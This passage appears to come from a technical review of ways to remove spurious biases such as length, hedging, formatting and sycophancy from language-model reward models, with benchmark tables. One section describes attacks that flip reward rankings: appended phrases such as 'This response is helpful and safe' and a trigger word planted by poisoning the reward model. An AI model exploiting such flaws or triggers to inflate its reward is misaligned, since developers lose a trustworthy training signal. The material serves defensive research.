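Replacing one layer after training worked about as well as correcting the whole network during training. Mean accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points, as expected when a classifier stops using a cue that usually works. Kirichenko and colleagues also describe a follow-up by Izmailov and colleagues (2022), which found that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from specialized methods such as Group DRO.

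Another experiment, with a smaller network trained from scratch, showed the limits of this repair. Each image had a digit in the top half and a harder core image in the bottom half, much as in the work of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network's accuracy in the worst group was 0%. A new last layer could still recover the core feature if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but it did much less well with photographs of cars and trucks. When the digit didn't match the label in 1% of training images, the new layer recovered the core feature even from the photographs, almost as well as a network trained without the digits. Preference data contain far more conflict pairs than that, so length alone is unlikely to keep a reward model from representing correctness.

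Retraining the last layer also did little to reduce a preference for texture over shape. A network trained on ImageNet classified by shape in 21.4% of images where the two conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained on the altered images from the start classified by shape 81.4% of the time.

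### Deleting one direction from a reward model

Mechanistic reward shaping, the method of Fein and colleagues, deletes a direction such as the one for wordiness described earlier. If p is the unit vector for the bias, the method replaces h with

h − α(p·h)p,

where α is normally 1. With a linear reward head, this is the same as replacing w with w − α(w·p)p, so a developer could make the change once and score responses as usual.

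Finding p requires contrasting answers but no preference labels. For hedging, the contrasting answers were identical except that one began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Before the edit, all five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. Adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. After the edit, every model favored direct answers on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers on those it had ranked incorrectly.

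Deleting too much can remove useful information. In a related test, each answer ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for high confidence and whether it had ranked the answers correctly. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at a deletion strength of α = 1 but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For a Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at α = 0.5 but fell to 0.10 at α = 1.

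The length edit worked on models with opposite biases. On RewardBench 2, it reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 in the old DeBERTa model, which favored long answers. In Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which penalized wordy solutions in mathematics, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, both with the length edit alone and with the edits for length, hedging and answer position combined.

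The edit also helped when the reward models chose the best of 64 answers. On school mathematics, the average correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007 in absolute value, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On general instructions, the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five models. This test used a new length direction, found from 293 similar prompts, because the one from mathematics might not suit open-ended answers.

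### Biases that resist a linear edit

Fein and colleagues call a bias low-complexity if deleting one or a few directions reduces it without much harm, and high-complexity otherwise. They classify length, hedging and answer position as low-complexity, and agreement with the user and sensitivity to the style of particular language models as high-complexity. These classes are defined by how well the deletion works, so they don't explain why it works poorly for some biases.

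To test agreement, the researchers added a user's suggestion to questions that a reward model could answer. The models favored agreeing in 24% to 63% of cases when the suggestion was wrong, and in 60% to nearly 100% when it was right. A linear edit could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other trade-offs. This makes sense because deleting a direction for agreement lowers the reward for agreeing whether or not the user is right.

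The style bias is weaker. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured how much more probability it assigned to a response than the other nine did, then correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Some of this correlation could reflect quality rather than style, because better language models write better answers.

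### Choosing an edit for each dataset

A developer may not know which bias matters most on a new set of prompts. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares edits for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. It trains an encoder on about 54,000 Skywork preference pairs to give each attribute its own coordinate z. Text measurements such as word counts tie each coordinate to its attribute, and controlled rewrites show which way the coordinate should move for most attributes.

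The edit changes only the reward head:

w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C, where C = Cov(h, z).

At λ = 1, the score has no linear correlation with z on the source data. Beyond 1, the edit starts to penalize what the model used to reward. For each attribute, the method picks the λ that changes scores the most while lowering accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs by at most two points. On a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then applies up to four edits. This step needs no labels. With 100 pairs from each part of one benchmark, the top choice matched the choice from the full data in 89% of trials.

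The table gives average accuracy for five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Arena-StyleConflict contains 1,000 real comparisons in which people preferred the shorter response, and JudgeBiasBench covers seven kinds of superficial bias.

| Correction | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Further training with added pairs, as in *RRM* | 56.7% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
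| Further training with attribute rewrites | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| BiasReducer, up to four edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

The first two benchmarks consist entirely of conflict pairs, so a reward model that had started to favor short answers would also improve on them. Liu and colleagues do not report results on RM-Bench Easy or Normal, which would reveal such a bias. On Arena-StyleConflict, the method set λ to 1.5 for length in one model, well past the point where the correlation disappears. The limit on lost accuracy offers some protection, but only on pairs that resemble the Skywork data.

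Using the covariance as C raised Hard accuracy by 6.2 points, while using the encoder's own direction for an attribute raised it by only 0.5. The covariance captures everything in h that varies with the attribute in natural responses. That makes the edit stronger, but if longer responses in the source data are also better, the edit will also remove some of the model's sensitivity to quality.

Results from policy training are more reassuring. The researchers trained two small language models, using a Mistral-7B reward model in its original and edited forms. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 331 words with the original reward model and 285 with the edited one, while a Claude model's rating of their quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. For a Llama model, average length fell from 318 words to 291 and the quality rating was unchanged. The share of sycophantic answers also fell, from 8% to 4% for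 one model and from 11% to 3% for the other, though with only 100 test prompts these differences amount to a few answers.

### Switching off formatting features

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because a program can strip Markdown without changing a word. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write each of 500 responses twice, once in Markdown and once in plain text. They ran both versions through a reward model and used sparse autoencoders, which other researchers had trained on the base language model, to split its activations into features.

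The method scores each feature by its average increase under Markdown, divided by how much that increase varies from pair to pair, and selects the ten highest-scoring features from the first ten layers. Most of the leading candidates were in layers 1 to 3, and one responded to the asterisks that mark bold text. When the reward model scores a response, the method sets the ten selected features to zero at every ordinary token, turns the remaining features back into activations and passes those to the next layer.

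| Reward model | Easy: before | Easy: after | Normal: before | Normal: after | Hard: before | Hard: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 | 83.9 | 74.9 | 74.1 | 47.3 | 56.5 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 87.8 | 81.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 47.5 | 54.9 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 78.3 | 73.7 | 73.0 | 53.7 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 85.5 | 81.3 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 51.0 | 54.4 |
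| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 | 75.1 | 43.8 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9 | 86.4 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 33.9 | 44.2 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B-sftreg | 87.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 39.1 | 44.8 |

Across the six Llama models, average accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. The largest gain on Hard was 10.3 points, for the Tulu model. Wang and colleagues cite a gain of 13.2 points for SteerRM, but this is weaker evidence of how the method would do on new data because the features were found using samples from RM-Bench itself. After the edit, the six models still averaged 83.0% on Easy and 53.5% on Hard. Much of that gap may come from length, which RM-Bench also varies and the edit does not target.

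Sun and colleagues argue that an edit works only if it uses sparse features. When they instead subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations, overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. But that baseline subtracts the same vector from every response, formatted or not. The projection that Fein and colleagues used removes only as much of the direction as a response contains, and it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by less than a point. The baseline's failure therefore doesn't rule out other edits that work without sparse features.

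Reusing features found in one model to correct another can also be risky. Features from the Skywork model raised the Tulu model's Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% and its Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. The two models share a base architecture and probably represent formatting in similar ways, but their scores depend on it differently.

### Repairing preferences that flip

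*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to a broader problem. It studies changes to a response pair that reverse the reward model's ranking but should not affect which response is better. Some are paraphrases, which GPT-4o revised until the ranking flipped. Others append a warning to the better response and a phrase such as "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse one. A third kind uses a trigger word planted by deliberately poisoning the reward model.

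The paper tests two repairs. Feature steering finds the features that the changes activate most and suppresses or reverses them. Residual correction leaves the original network alone and adds a term c to its score,

c = v·LayerNorm(z) + b,

where z holds all the autoencoder's features for a response, and v and b are learned. Training pushes c to restore the right ranking on altered pairs and to stay near zero on unaltered ones. This is close to last-layer retraining, except that the new linear layer reads from the middle of the network and supplements the old head.

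These are the results on a harmlessness dataset. The tests included only pairs that the model ranked correctly before they were altered and incorrectly afterward, so accuracy without a repair is 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered versions.

| Reward model and change | Repair | Original pairs | Altered pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, paraphrase | Steering | 85.8% | 29.5% | 81.4% |
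| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, paraphrase | Correction | 93.8% | 20.5% | 87.1% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, added phrases | Steering | 83.9% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, added phrases | Correction | 96.1% | 81.3% | 86.4% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 4B, paraphrase | Steering | 76.8% | 44.0% | 59.6% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 4B, paraphrase | Correction | 93.5% | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 4B, added phrases | Steering | 74.8% | 60.5% | 57.9% |
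| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 4B, added phrases | Correction | 93.9% | 95.2% | 82.6% |

Without repair, the two models score 87.0% and 83.0% on RewardBench 2. Residual correction preserved this accuracy and nearly solved the problem of added phrases, but neither repair restored half of the rankings reversed by paraphrase. A fixed phrase probably activates a few consistent features, while a paraphrase changes many words in different ways. Feature steering is also well suited to the planted trigger. It recovered 95.1% of the reversed rankings, while residual correction recovered 21.3% on the same dataset.

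### Bias substitution

A repair can succeed on all these tests and still make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues call one way this happens reward bias substitution: suppressing one bias shifts the pressure of optimization to another. They start from the policy that best balances reward against staying close to a reference policy π_ref,

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β),

where R is the reward model's score and a smaller β means stronger optimization. The resulting answers depend on R and also on which features go together in the reference policy's answers.

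A small example shows why. Suppose a reward model gives a weight of 1 to length and 0.5 to confidence, and a repair removes the weight on length. Let both features follow a Gaussian distribution under the reference policy, with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of −0.5 or 0.5. With β = 1, the optimized policy shifts their averages as follows:

| Under the reference policy | Length: before repair | Length: after repair | Confidence: before repair | Confidence: after repair |
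|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are less confident | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Longer answers are more confident | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the push toward long answers had been canceling the push toward confident ones, so the repair makes answers more confident. In the second row, the repair makes answers less confident. Both rows use the same reward model and the same repair, so every score on a fixed set of test answers is also the same.

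Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four reference policies for which the same repair to the same reward model has four different outcomes: a clean success, a success that also shifts another bias, a substitution and an overcorrection. No measure computed on a fixed test distribution can distinguish these outcomes, even if it uses the true reward. RM-Bench accuracy and the main RewardBench 2 score are both such measures. To tell the outcomes apart, a developer has to compare the policies' answers before and after the repair, checking their true quality and their other spurious features.

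Their main experiment is the one described earlier, in which a length penalty made a small Llama policy overconfident. The penalty subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens, and they trained four policies at each of three values of λ.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
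| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. The penalty clearly did harm, but the experiment is a less direct test of repairing a reward model. The researchers chose the size of the penalty instead of matching it to a measured bias, and their reward model was the Skywork one that already penalized wordy mathematics, so some of the harm may be overcorrection.

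A second experiment tested published repairs on five reward models, each used to pick the best of many answers. One repair, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve to the relation between score and length and subtracts it from the score. On general instructions, this cut the average correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four newer models now favored shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias. In mathematics, the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points for one model. Mechanistic reward shaping did better, improving results for four of the five models.

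Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. BiasReducer comes closer than most because it measured quality, verbosity and sycophancy after policy training. Its evaluator also rated unsupported confidence, the feature that increased under the length penalty, but the paper does not report those ratings.

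### Whether the objection applies to earlier corrections

The theorem compares two reward functions and the policies trained on them, so it applies whether a developer got the second function by editing a finished model or by training a new one. The review therefore includes methods that act during training, such as ODIN and Shen and colleagues' product of experts.

Correcting a reward model during training can even increase its reliance on other features. Deleting length from a finished linear model leaves the weight on formatting unchanged, provided the two have separate directions. A model trained without access to length will put more weight on formatting to compensate. Suppose length and formatting each favor the chosen response by 0.2 on average, each has a mean squared difference of 1, and the average product of their differences is 0.5. By the small-margin formula used earlier, ordinary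 training gives each feature a weight of 0.27. If the training data includes tied pairs that differ only in length, and these hold the weight on length at zero, the weight on formatting rises to 0.40.

Unlike deletion, retraining may also teach the model more about correctness. DynaCF's higher accuracy on Normal is a sign of this, whereas patterning left accuracy on Normal almost unchanged. If the core feature gains enough weight, the policy can improve even though other shortcuts remain. Checking whether it does requires the same tests on the policy's answers.

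### What each repair costs

The repairs differ most in the examples they need and in how precisely a developer must know the bias beforehand.

| Repair | Examples needed | Must the developer name the bias? | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Labeled examples, balanced across groups | Yes | The last layer |
| Mechanistic reward shaping | Contrasting answers, such as those for 293 prompts | Yes | None |
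| SteerRM | 500 responses with and without formatting | Yes | None, if a suitable autoencoder exists |
| Residual correction | Altered pairs whose right ranking is known | Yes, by example | An autoencoder and a linear layer |
| BiasReducer | About 67,000 preference pairs, plus unlabeled responses from the new dataset | It chooses from seven prepared attributes | An encoder |

Patterning needs only a benchmark on which the bias lowers accuracy, but it requires thousands of hours of computation and a new training run. Changing the reward head adds no computation when scoring a response. SteerRM runs an autoencoder at each edited layer for every response it scores, and this extra computation becomes significant when a policy generates millions of answers.

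Checking for substitution adds work to every method. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repaired reward model with at least two reference policies, either by selecting the best of many answers or by running reinforcement learning briefly, while tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. This check could easily take more work than the repair itself if the repair is an edit that needs only a few hundred examples and no training.
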